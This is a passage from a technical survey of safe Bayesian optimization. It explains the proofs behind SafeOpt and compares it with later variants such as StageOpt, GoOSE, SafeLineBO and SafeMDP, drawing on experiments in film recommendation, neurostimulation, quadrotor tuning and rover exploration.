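The safe set does not change after round 3. Option 2 has turned out to be mediocre, and its lower bound of 0.8 is too low to certify option 3. But its upper bound of 1.3 shows that it could still certify option 3, and its interval is the widest, so the learner tries it again. The new reading gives the interval $[1.05, 1.4]$, and the intersection with the old one is $[1.05, 1.3]$. The new lower bound is just high enough to certify option 3. Once the learner has measured option 3, options 0 to 2 are no longer potential maximizers, because none of their upper bounds reaches 1.9. After six trials the learner recommends option 4, which is the best option.

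With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the learner would have stopped at the start of round 4, when the widest interval was exactly 0.5, and recommended option 0, which is half as good as option 4. This would still have satisfied the guarantee, because the reachable set for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ contains only options 0 and 1. The reachable set for $\varepsilon = 0.4$ also contains only those two, so the learner got further than the theory guarantees.

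### Why every trial is safe

The proof assumes that $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ and that every interval in every round contains the true value, which the choice of $b$ ensures with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. It goes by induction on the certified set. Every option in $S_0$ is safe by assumption. Suppose that every option in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, and take any $x'$ in $S_t$. By step 2 some $x$ in $S_{t-1}$ has $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, and therefore

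$$f(x') \ \ge\ f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ h.$$

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second from the validity of the interval, and the third from the certificate. So every option in $S_t$ is safe, including the learner's choice $x_t$.

The middle of the argument uses only the validity of the interval at $x$, not the safety of $x$. A longer chain of certificates is therefore no more likely to fail. Option 4 depends on option 3, which depends on option 2, and so on back to the seed, but every certificate relies on the same event, that all the intervals are valid. If that event fails, one bad interval can mislead the learner about everything beyond it.

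The learner also has a point to evaluate in every round, because intersecting the intervals keeps the certified set from shrinking. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, which uses the same rule for the certified set and gives full proofs, shows that the set never grows beyond $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$, the reachable set for a learner with perfect measurements. The proof is again by induction. The lower bound at $x$ that certifies $x'$ is at most $f(x)$, and the reachability operator uses $f(x)$ itself, so it also adds $x'$.

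### Why a standstill ends or is final

A run of SafeOpt is divided into stages during which the certified set does not change. Rounds 3 and 4 of the example form one stage. During a stage, upper bounds can only fall and lower bounds can only rise, so options can leave the groups of expanders and potential maximizers but none can enter. The learner keeps measuring the most uncertain option in these groups, and the widest interval narrows until it is at most $\varepsilon$. When new options join the certified set, both groups may grow again.

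Suppose now that every expander has an interval no wider than $\varepsilon$, and that the set still does not grow. Could there be an option $x'$ outside it that the reachability operator would add? If so, some certified $x$ would satisfy

$$f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Since $u_t(x) \ge f(x)$, this $x$ would pass the optimistic test and be an expander, so its interval would be no wider than $\varepsilon$. Its lower bound would then be at least $f(x) - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $x'$, and the set would grow after all. So if the set has stopped growing, it already contains all of $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. This argument needs optimism. Because the upper bound is never below $f$, every certified option that could expand the set remains an expander until the learner has measured it well enough.

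A similar argument covers the recommendation. Let $x^*$ be the best certified option. Its upper bound is at least $f(x^*)$, and no other option can have a lower bound above $f(x^*)$, so $x^*$ is always a potential maximizer. When the learner stops, its interval is no wider than $\varepsilon$, which puts its lower bound at $f(x^*) - \varepsilon$ or higher. The recommended option $\hat{x}$ has the highest lower bound of all, so

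$$f(\hat{x}) \ \ge\ f(x^*) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon.$$

Together these arguments give the main theorem of Sui and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial satisfies $f(x_t) \ge h$, and the recommended option is within $\varepsilon$ of the reachable optimum after a finite number of rounds. The theorem also gives an upper bound on that number.

### Why plain optimism gets stuck

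A simpler method would keep the certified set and drop the rest. Safe-UCB, which Sui and colleagues included for comparison, always tries the certified option with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \bigl(\mu_{t-1}(x) + b\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\bigr).$$

Safe-UCB is as safe as SafeOpt, since the safety proof holds for any choice within $S_t$. In the example it also makes the same first three trials, at options 0, 1 and 2. The upper bounds are then 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3, so it measures option 0 again. The upper bound there never falls below the true value of 1.5, so Safe-UCB never returns to option 2. It finishes with a value of 1.5, when one more trial at option 2 would have made it possible to reach 3.0.

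Letting the multiplier $b$ grow over time, as the theory prescribes, does not solve this problem. The upper bound of option 2 then rises slowly, and Safe-UCB measures option 2 again whenever that bound passes 1.5, but only often enough to keep the bound near 1.5. The interval is symmetric about a prediction of about 1.2, so the lower bound stays near 0.9, below the 1.0 needed to certify option 3. More generally, Safe-UCB tends to neglect a boundary option if its value falls short of the best certified value by more than it exceeds the level needed to certify its neighbour. Ignoring such an option is right in ordinary optimization, because it cannot be the best one, but in safe exploration measuring it may be the only way to reach a better one.

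SafeOpt avoids this by including expanders as candidates whatever their value and by ranking candidates by uncertainty. But it may use trials on poor options at the edge of the safe region when nothing good lies beyond them.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) keeps the simple rule but adds an exploration phase before it. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, first tries options from the seed set at random for a fixed number of rounds. It uses the results to estimate the safety function and certify a larger set, then starts choosing the option with the highest upper bound. The first phase has to be long enough for the certified set to contain the best option with high probability. This can work if measurements in the seed set reveal enough about the function elsewhere. In the example they don't, because even perfect knowledge of option 0 certifies nothing beyond distance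 1.5. The learner has to measure option 1 before it can go further.

### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB and with GP-UCB, which ignores the safety threshold, on one set of artificial functions and two sets of recorded data.

The artificial test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid over the unit square. For each function, separate runs of 100 trials were started from 100 random safe points. $L$ was estimated from the slopes of several random functions drawn from the same process. Success was measured by the gap between the reachable optimum and the best value tried so far. SafeOpt had a smaller average gap than Safe-UCB, which in some runs failed to expand past boundary points only slightly above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB went beyond the reachable optimum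 but made a number of unsafe trials. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to go below the threshold.

This test was deliberately favorable because the functions came from the same process the model assumed. In practice, users have to guess the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also note that the 2015 paper does not report its exact settings, so readers cannot tell how the low violation rate depended on the multiplier.

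The film test used MovieLens, a collection of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues used the ratings of a training group to describe each film by 20 numbers, so that films with similar numbers should get similar ratings from the same person. For each remaining user, the algorithms had up to 300 rounds to recommend films, with the average rating as the threshold. They could choose only films the user had rated, and they received the stored rating as the response. GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. For the *Return of the Jedi* fan from the first section, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and Safe-UCB with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. All eight recommendations scored above the threshold. Over the whole test, SafeOpt covered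 slightly more of the reachable set than Safe-UCB.

For the spinal test, Sui and colleagues described each electrode configuration by four numbers giving the positions of the cathode and the anode. They fitted the kernel to the 351 recorded stimulations of injured rats and again allowed up to 300 rounds. GP-UCB soon chose a configuration whose muscle response was too weak. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set and obtained very similar average responses.

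The film and spinal tests replayed recorded data, so nobody received a new recommendation and no rat received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen. A replay can show which options an algorithm would pick but not how a subject would respond to that particular sequence, for example if the muscles tire. In the spinal test, the learner also used a kernel fitted to data from the task itself, which a clinic would not have for a new patient. Safe-UCB did nearly as well as SafeOpt on both sets of recordings, so the evidence that expanders matter in practice comes from the artificial functions.

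### Live use on patients and animals

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* describes the closest thing to a live clinical test of SafeOpt's expansion rule. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first grows the certified set as SafeOpt does, except that it tries only expanders, and then optimizes. One tetraplegic patient with a 32-channel electrode went through 564 trials of a gripping task over 10 weeks. The algorithm chose the electrode patterns, and for each one the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. They report that the algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern, and that after about 400 trials its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that the certified set had reached its full extent after 300 to 400 trials, but this was a clinical judgment that the algorithm could not check. The method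 also relied on the patient's responses staying the same over the 10 weeks, although the therapy was meant to change them.

Deep brain stimulation, which suppresses tremor through implanted electrodes, also requires finding good settings without causing side effects. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested an automatic system on 15 patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the patients rated any side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). In the first phase, with ten patients, a neurologist set the highest permitted amplitude in advance. The second phase, with seven patients, including two from the first, instead used a certified set in the style of SafeOpt. The set started at 1 volt on each of four electrode contacts and could grow in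 steps of 0.2 volts up to a limit of 5 volts.

Unlike SafeOpt, the system used no Lipschitz constant, and it chose the next setting by looking for the trial expected to reveal most about the best achievable value. It also avoided repeating a setting, whereas SafeOpt may need repeats to get past a standstill. Because dropping the Lipschitz constant makes expansion more aggressive, the researchers added their own limits. In the initial search, which used one contact at a time, the amplitude on a contact could rise by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt no side effects there, by at most 0.5 volts after mild side effects, and not at all after moderate or severe ones. The certified set grew only as far as both the algorithm and these limits allowed, so the study cannot show how much of the protection came from the algorithm.

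In this phase, the search tried an average of 17.7 settings per patient before it converged, compared with 15.1 when a neurologist chose the limits. An earlier study that worked through a fixed grid needed 25.2, though with different patients. Tremor was comparable at the best automatic settings and the patients' usual clinical settings. Of the seven patients, three preferred the automatic setting, one preferred the clinical one, and three had no preference.

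*SAFE-OPT* (2024) reports a test in live rats of a separate algorithm with almost the same name as SafeOpt. Stimulation that was too strong impaired the rats' performance in a spatial memory task, and the threshold differed from rat to rat. The developers built a simulation from a first group's data, used it to configure the algorithm, and then ran the algorithm on new rats alongside ordinary, unconstrained Bayesian optimization. SAFE-OPT found a high amplitude that did not harm performance, needed about as many trials as the unconstrained method, and never exceeded the animal's own threshold.

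*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* describes the algorithm that chose stimulations for the patient in a wheelchair. This algorithm departs further from SafeOpt because it uses optimistic estimates of safety as well. Its developers warn that this may lead to more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

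## Reducing the number of experiments spent on expansion

SafeOpt tries to certify every option it can reach, so it keeps testing poor options at the edge of the certified safe set even after it has found a very good one. This waste grows with the number of tunable parameters. With one parameter, a certified row of options has only two ends, while with two parameters, a certified square of 15 by 15 options has 56 options along its edge.

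SafeOpt also takes a lot of computing time to find its expanders, because it checks every certified option against every uncertified one. With 10,000 options, half of them certified, that makes 25 million pairs per round. Without a Lipschitz constant, the program also has to add a hypothetical reading to the model for each certified option. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes a faster method that gives the same result. SafeOpt needs only the most uncertain candidate, so the program first finds the widest interval among the potential maximizers. It then checks only certified options with wider intervals, starting from the widest, and stops at the first expander. Usually it checks only a few options or none. This reduces computing time but not the number of trials.

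### Expanding first, then optimizing

StageOpt, the algorithm behind the ten-week spinal stimulation trial, divides the run into two stages. In the first, the learner tries only expanders and always picks the most uncertain one:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t} \max_i w_t^i(x),$$

where $i$ runs over the safety functions and $w_t^i(x)$ is the width of the interval for function $i$. Once every expander has an interval narrower than $\varepsilon$, the certified set contains the whole reachable set, for the reason given in the previous section. The learner then switches to an ordinary optimizer restricted to the certified set. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* uses GP-UCB, which tries the option with the highest upper confidence bound.

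StageOpt saves trials in its second stage, where it uses GP-UCB. SafeOpt chooses among the potential maximizers by uncertainty, so it may measure a less promising option first. GP-UCB starts with the more promising option, and a good result can rule out the other without a trial.

Separating expansion from optimization also helps when safety and performance have different units. SafeOpt has to compare the width of an interval for temperature, for example, with the width of one for gripping force, so the function with the larger numbers determines which experiment it chooses. In StageOpt, performance does not influence expansion. The two stages can also use different kinds of measurement. A clinic could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage, then ask them which of two stimulations worked better in the second. An optimizer designed for such comparisons can then replace GP-UCB.

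In the 2018 simulations, the options formed a 25 by 25 grid over two parameters, and the values of each safety function varied a tenth as much as performance. The researchers drew 30 combinations of functions for each setting and started 10 runs of 100 trials from different seeds. StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner, though they performed similarly in the simplest setting, which had one safety function. The researchers also ran the method of Gelbart and colleagues with a permitted failure probability of 0.1% per trial, so that the total over 100 trials would be 10%. This limit made the method so conservative that it failed to find the best option.

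In theory, StageOpt keeps SafeOpt's guarantees. In these simulations, however, the learner moved on to the second stage when the certified set had not grown for 10 rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. That rule gives up the guarantee of complete expansion, because the set can start growing again after a pause of more than 10 rounds. StageOpt also doesn't reduce the number of trials in regions where performance is poor, because it explores all such regions before it starts to optimize.

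### Expanding only towards a target

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). GoOSE leaves the search for the best option to an ordinary optimizer that does not account for safety. When the optimizer proposes an uncertified option, GoOSE runs safe trials to find out whether it can certify that option.

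For this purpose GoOSE keeps two sets. With a safety function $g$, the pessimistic set contains every option that the learner can certify now. It comes from the operator

$$p_t(S) = \{\, x \in D : \text{some } z \in S \text{ has } \ell_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge h \,\},$$

which the program applies again and again until the set stops growing. SafeOpt applies this test once per round. If the bounds are good enough for each option in a chain of $m$ options to certify the next, SafeOpt needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the chain and GoOSE needs one.

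The optimistic set contains every option that the learner might still certify if all the readings turned out as well as the intervals allow. Its operator uses the upper bound and subtracts the accuracy $\varepsilon$:

$$o_t^\varepsilon(S) = \{\, x \in D : \text{some } z \in S \text{ has } u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \varepsilon \ge h \,\}.$$

The optimizer proposes only options from the optimistic set. An option outside that set is out of reach even in the best case, so there is no point in working towards it. The learner tries only options in the pessimistic set, which is its certified set.

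At the start the optimistic set contains every option. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The optimizer proposes a target $x^*$ from the optimistic set.
2. If $x^*$ is in the certified set, the learner tries it, passes the result to the optimizer and returns to step 1.
3. If not, the learner ranks the uncertified options in the optimistic set by a priority score, such as their closeness to $x^*$. It takes the highest-ranked option $z$ that a good reading could certify at once, meaning that some certified $x$ has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$ and satisfies $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,z) \ge h$. Among all such $x$, it tries the most uncertain.
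4. The learner updates the intervals and both sets. If $x^*$ has joined the certified set, the learner tries it. If $x^*$ has dropped out of the optimistic set, the optimizer has to propose another target. Otherwise the learner repeats step 3.

The priority score affects only speed. If every option has the same score, step 3 becomes the undirected expansion of the 2016 rover algorithm. A sensible score makes the learner expand towards the target and ignore the rest of the edge.

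The main theorem holds for any score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and GoOSE needs no more safety measurements than a fixed bound, which it approaches only if the optimizer's proposals force it to explore everything. The optimizer therefore behaves as if it had started with a fixed safe set at least as large as the reachable set for accuracy $\varepsilon$. If the optimizer is guaranteed to find the best option in such a set, it will also find it when combined with GoOSE, after some extra trials for safety, even though GoOSE may not learn the whole safe region.

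Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE with GP-UCB as the optimizer on random functions that each served as both the performance and the safety function. They used 40 functions of one parameter, with 200 options and runs of about 30 trials, and 10 functions of two parameters, with 625 options and about 50 trials. GoOSE had a lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the difference was larger with two parameters. Average regret is the mean shortfall from the best reachable value over all trials, so every poor edge option that SafeOpt deliberately tries adds to its regret. That is the right measure if each trial is a treatment that a patient receives, but it is less informative about how good the final recommendation is. The functions also came from the same Gaussian process that the learner assumed. The tests set $b = 3$ and used the model certificate in place of $L$, and the theorem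 does not prove complete exploration for those choices.

### One problem, three algorithms

Suppose seven options, numbered $-3$ to 3, lie in a row one unit apart, with option 0 as the seed. Safety and performance are separate functions, and each trial measures both. For safety, $h = 0$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. All seven options are safe, but the learner starts without this information. Its safety interval for an untried option is $[-0.6, 2.4]$, and a trial narrows it to $[1.2, 1.6]$. Since $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$ is above $h$, a trial certifies the options one unit away, but none further off. A simulator has supplied a rough interval for the performance of each option.

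| Option | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, from the simulator | 2.5 to 6.5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 6.6 | 5.5 to 7 |

Trying an option determines its performance to within 0.1. Option 3 is the best, with a true value of 6.8. When two candidates are equally uncertain, the learner tries the one with the lower number.

| Algorithm | Options tried, in order | Trials |
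|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 0, −1, −2, −3, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| StageOpt | 0, −1, −2, 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| GoOSE with GP-UCB | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |

SafeOpt tries option $-3$ because it might be the best so far and its performance interval, 4 units wide, is the widest. StageOpt skips it in the first stage because there is nothing beyond it to certify. In the second stage, GP-UCB tries option 3, whose upper bound is 7, and the result of at least 6.7 rules out option $-3$, whose upper bound is 6.5. In GoOSE, the optimizer proposes option 3 at the start. The learner reaches it through options 0, 1 and 2, and never has a reason to go left.

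The number of trials SafeOpt needs depends on their order. If ties went to the higher number, it would reach option 3 early, rule out option $-3$ and finish in six trials, while GoOSE would still need four. But GoOSE's advantage comes from the simulator. If the upper bound for option $-3$ had been 7.5, the optimizer would have proposed it first, and GoOSE would have tried all seven options. An optimistic optimizer tends to propose options in unexplored regions, so GoOSE saves trials only where there is already some reason to expect poor performance.

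### Choosing by expected information

An expander either might certify something or it might not, and SafeOpt treats a remote chance and a good one alike. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* replaces this test with a measure of how much a trial is likely to teach. Let $s_z$ be 1 if an option $z$ is safe and 0 if it is not. The entropy $H(s_z)$ measures the learner's doubt about the answer. It is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, but only 0.011 bits if the learner is 99.9% sure. The expected information from a trial at $x$ is the average amount by which its reading $y_x$ would reduce this doubt:

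$$I(y_x; s_z) = H(s_z) - \mathbb{E}_{y_x}\bigl[H(s_z \mid y_x)\bigr].$$

The learner chooses the certified $x$ and the option $z$ that maximize this score. It runs few trials to learn about options that are almost certainly unsafe or too far away for a reading at $x$ to be informative. To also find the best option, the method combines this score with one that measures how much a trial would reveal about the best value.

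The score varies smoothly with $x$ and $z$, so a numerical optimizer can search continuous settings without a grid or a set of expanders. The method uses the model certificate, so its safety depends on the kernel, and it approaches the best value in a reachable set defined by the model rather than in SafeOpt's reachable set.

### Separate safety functions and the quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues call their version of SafeOpt for several safety functions SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". Berkenkamp and colleagues treat performance and all the safety functions as one function of two inputs, the option $x$ and an index $i$. The index is 0 for performance and $1, \dots, q$ for the safety functions. One Gaussian process can then model them all, and its kernel can express that some of them rise and fall together. The learner tries

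$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} \max_i w_t^i(x),$$

the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions.

SafeOpt's theorem also holds for $q$ safety functions. Each trial then yields $q+1$ readings, so the information gain in the confidence multiplier grows faster, which widens the confidence intervals. If the functions have different scales, the researchers suggest dividing each interval's width by that function's prior standard deviation.

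They tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. In every experiment they accepted the weaker safety guarantee of $b = 2$ and used the model certificate, for which there is no proof that the learner explores the whole reachable set.

In the first experiment, already reported in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, the learner tuned two gains of a linear controller. One gain set how strongly the drone reacted to a position error, and the other damped its speed. In each flight the drone had to move one metre to the side within five seconds. The only safety requirement was that performance not fall much below that of the starting gains. The 10,000 candidate settings deliberately included some that would certainly crash the drone, and ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with a setting that made the controller unstable. The safe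 learner made 30 flights without performance falling below the safety threshold. The best gains moved the drone quickly and smoothly, whereas the starting gains had given a poor response.

The researchers had to set the threshold somewhat below the performance of the starting gains, because a threshold equal to that performance would have left the learner no safety margin for certifying a neighbouring setting.

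The second experiment showed why separate safety functions matter. The learner tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a time constant and a damping ratio, to reduce the average position error during the same one-metre move. With a threshold on performance alone, it tried ever shorter time constants, which made the drone react more aggressively, until a serious crash ended the run. The performance measure in the first experiment had penalized strong control commands, but the position error did not. In the 2021 journal version, Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that performance drops abruptly when the drone crashes. A Gaussian process of this kind assumes that nearby settings perform similarly, so it did not predict the drop from the good flights just before it.

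They then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that oscillates around its target turns quickly. This left little room to spare, since the move is hard to make at less than 0.4 radians per second. With this limit, the learner stopped expanding before it violated either constraint. It found that more damping allowed a slightly shorter time constant, which reduced the error.

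The same two parameters also had to keep the drone on a circle of radius one metre at a speed of one metre per second. The average error could not exceed 20 centimetres, and the limit on angular velocity still applied. The starting parameters made the drone lag behind and fly too small a circle. Tuning made it follow the circle much more closely, and every trial during tuning was safe.

In a final experiment, the researchers raised the drone's speed. They added speed to the model as a context, a condition that affects the results but that the learner does not optimize. Readings at one metre per second then gave information about somewhat higher speeds, and the researchers always chose the highest speed for which the learner could certify some parameters. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second without restarting the search, and any higher speed would have broken the limit on the error. The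 best parameters at this speed were less aggressive than those at one metre per second, so a single setting for all speeds would have been a poor compromise. When contexts are used, the theorem requires at least one certified option in every context that occurs. If there is none, the learner has to stop and request input from an expert.

These experiments tuned only two parameters at a time. The crash also shows that the guarantee covers only the safety functions the user has written down.

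### Many parameters

SafeOpt needs a list of candidate settings, so it is hard to use with more than three parameters. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 settings for two parameters, a trillion for six and $10^{80}$ for forty. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids the full grid by searching along one line at a time, where a grid of 100 points is easy to handle. Its algorithm, SafeLineBO, draws a line through the best setting found so far, usually in a random direction, runs SafeOpt along it, and then repeats the process from the best setting on that line. All the readings go into one Gaussian process for the full set of parameters, so the search along each line uses the readings from earlier ones.

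The price is slower convergence on the best setting overall. After $K$ random lines, the distance from the best value is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{2/(d_e - 1)} + \varepsilon.$$

The effective dimension $d_e$ is the number of independent directions in which the function changes. In a machine with 40 parameters, $d_e$ may be much smaller because some parameters duplicate one another. The user doesn't have to know $d_e$. Halving the first term takes four times as many lines when $d_e = 5$ and about 740,000 times as many when $d_e = 40$.

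The search does better near a good setting. If the function is bowl-shaped there, a random line points partly downhill (this method minimizes the function), and searching along each line removes, on average, a fixed share of the remaining error. In a perfectly round bowl with 40 parameters, that share is one fortieth, so about 28 lines halve the error.

Both rates assume that the search along a line can reach the best point on it. A safe search may have to stop at a stretch it cannot certify, even if a safe path around it exists in another direction. A search along a later line may find that path, but these results do not guarantee it. SafeLineBO therefore keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee on each line but loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the reachable optimum across all parameters.

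Kirschner and colleagues developed the method for SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by an electron accelerator. Operators regularly have to retune it, which takes time away from experiments, and some settings cause the beam to lose too many electrons. The method tuned up to 40 parameters on the real machine while staying within the safety limits. Each measurement takes less than a second, so a method that needs many measurements is practical.

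Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* that line search can take hundreds or thousands of trials, while one trial on a physical machine, such as a robot or motor, may take minutes and wear the machine out. Their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, is for roughly 6 to 20 parameters that affect one another, and it makes two changes to StageOpt.

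An additive kernel can reduce the number of experiments by modeling the function as a sum of parts, each depending on one parameter or a small group. For six parameters, there are 6 single effects and 15 pair effects. Each part is easier to learn than a general function of six parameters, because a measurement at one setting gives information about every other setting that shares a value with it. But safety then also depends on the assumption that the model includes every interaction that matters. If two parameter values are harmless separately but dangerous together, a model with only single effects cannot represent the danger and may certify the combination as safe. The user can include pairs or larger groups, but learning is then slower.

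The second change replaces the expanders with the options on the edge of the certified set:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\, x \in S_t : \min_i \bigl(\ell_t^i(x) - h_i\bigr) \le \tau \,\},$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance and $h_i$ the threshold for safety function $i$. During expansion the learner tries the most uncertain option in $\mathcal{B}_t$. The program can find these options in one pass through the certified set, without comparing pairs or adding hypothetical readings. The rule is a good substitute if uncertainty grows steadily from the measured options to the edge. That isn't always true once the learner has measured several options, and Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic where the condition fails. It doesn't affect the certificate, but the learner may miss options through which the set could have grown.

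The theorem about complete expansion requires trials that cover the whole reachable region closely enough. For six parameters with single effects only and a region one length scale wide in each direction, the formula gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ trials to reduce the function's remaining standard deviation to at most half the prior standard deviation of one single effect. This is far more than is practical in any hardware test, so the evidence for the method on real machines is experimental. Wang and colleagues used it to tune six gains that control the speed and currents of an electric motor. It found good gains in fewer trials than other safe methods, and no trial broke the hard limits on the motor's signals. For softer requirements, such as a minimum performance, they claim only that the algorithm kept to the permitted probability of failure.

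### Which method to use

| Situation | Sensible choice | What the user gives up or has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters, and little idea where the best option lies | SafeOpt | Trials on poor options at the edge |
| Safety and performance have different scales, or a complete map of the safe region is useful in itself | StageOpt | Expansion everywhere before optimization begins |
| Existing knowledge makes large parts of the region unpromising | GoOSE | An incomplete map, and savings that depend on the optimizer |
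| Continuous settings, a kernel the user trusts, no reliable Lipschitz constant | Information-theoretic selection | A reachable set that depends on the model |
| Hazards that performance does not reflect | SafeOpt-MC, or StageOpt or GoOSE with separate safety functions | Wider intervals, and no protection from hazards left out |
| Dozens of parameters and very quick measurements | SafeLineBO | The guarantee of finding the reachable optimum |
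| Roughly 6 to 20 interacting parameters and expensive trials | SafeCtrlBO | Assured expansion, and safety if the additive model is wrong |

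## Exploring when actions move the system

The algorithms described so far can go directly from any certified option to any other. For example, once a drone has landed, the engineer can load whichever certified gains the learner selects next. But a rover that measures the ground behind a hill has to drive there through safe cells and be able to leave again. A state that satisfies the safety threshold is therefore usable only if there is a safe path to it and back.

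The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. Here $x$ is a state, such as one cell of a map, and $T(x,a)$ is the state reached by taking action $a$ in $x$. The learner knows $T$ but not the safety function $g$. It must keep $g(x) \ge h$ at every state it passes through, including those where it takes no measurement.

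### Getting there and getting back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduced SafeMDP, which adds two conditions to SafeOpt's Lipschitz test. Let $S_{t-1}$ be the certified safe set from the previous round, and let $P_t$ be the set of states that pass the Lipschitz test from some state in $S_{t-1}$.

Reachability means that the learner can get to a state from the certified set, one move at a time:

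$$\text{Reach}(S) = S \cup \{\, x \in D : \text{some } z \in S \text{ and action } a \text{ have } T(z,a) = x \,\}.$$

Returnability means that it can get back to the certified set through states that pass the test. For a single move,

$$\text{Ret}(P,S) = S \cup \{\, x \in P : \text{some action } a \text{ has } T(x,a) \in S \,\}.$$

The way back may take several moves, so the program next adds the states that lead to these states, and continues until no more join. With $\overline{\text{Ret}}(P,S)$ for the result, the new certified set is

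$$S_t = P_t \cap \text{Reach}(S_{t-1}) \cap \overline{\text{Ret}}(P_t, S_{t-1}).$$

Suppose four states, numbered 0 to 3, lie in a row. The learner can stay where it is or move one state left or right, except at a ledge between states 1 and 2, where it can drop down but not climb back. All four states satisfy the threshold, and the learner's readings are good enough for all four to pass the Lipschitz test.

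| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed is state 0** | | | | |
| A path leads there | seed | yes | yes | yes |
| A path leads back | seed | yes | no | no |
| Certified in the end | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Seed is state 3** | | | | |
| A path leads there | no | no | yes | seed |
| A path leads back | yes | yes | yes | seed |
| Certified in the end | no | no | yes | yes |

State 2 is safe for a learner that starts at state 0, but the learner could not return from it. A learner that starts at state 3 could return from states 0 and 1 but cannot reach them. In either case, the reachable set therefore contains only two of the four safe states, and the reachable optimum may be worse than if the learner could jump to any safe state.

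Now suppose a ramp leads from state 3 up to state 0. The learner can then return from state 2 through state 3, but it must certify that state 3 is also safe before it drops down. Certifying state 2 from state 1 requires a lower bound of at least $h + L$ at state 1, while certifying state 3 requires at least $h + 2L$. If the bound lies between these values and no other reading helps, the learner has to stay above the ledge and measure again.

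Similarly, a path within the seed set must connect any two seed states. A single state where the learner can stay put is enough. A safe path then exists between any two certified states, because the learner can return from the first to the seed set and follow the route by which the second became reachable. SafeMDP can therefore pick the most uncertain expander, as SafeOpt would, and take the shortest safe path to it. The next expander may be far away, so the learner usually makes many more moves than measurements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state it visits is safe, and within a bounded number of measurements the certified set contains the whole reachable set for accuracy $\varepsilon$.

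### A crater and a destination

The 2016 experiment used a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars with one-metre cells. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety threshold at 25. The same slope may be safe to descend but unsafe to climb, so the algorithm inserts an extra state for each move and gives that state its own safety value. The rover can drive into a crater in one corner of the map but not out of it, as with the ledge in the example.

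SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Without the return check, the rover never attempted a steep climb, but it soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the safety threshold drove over the crater's edge and then attempted an unsafe move. Its return check was useless because the transition rule treats the map as flat and every cell as accessible. A version that measured the most uncertain certified move, whether or not it was an expander, was safe but covered only a small part of the area. The comparison shows what each check contributes, but it is weaker evidence of how a rover would perform on terrain the model wasn't tuned for, because the researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration at this resolution.

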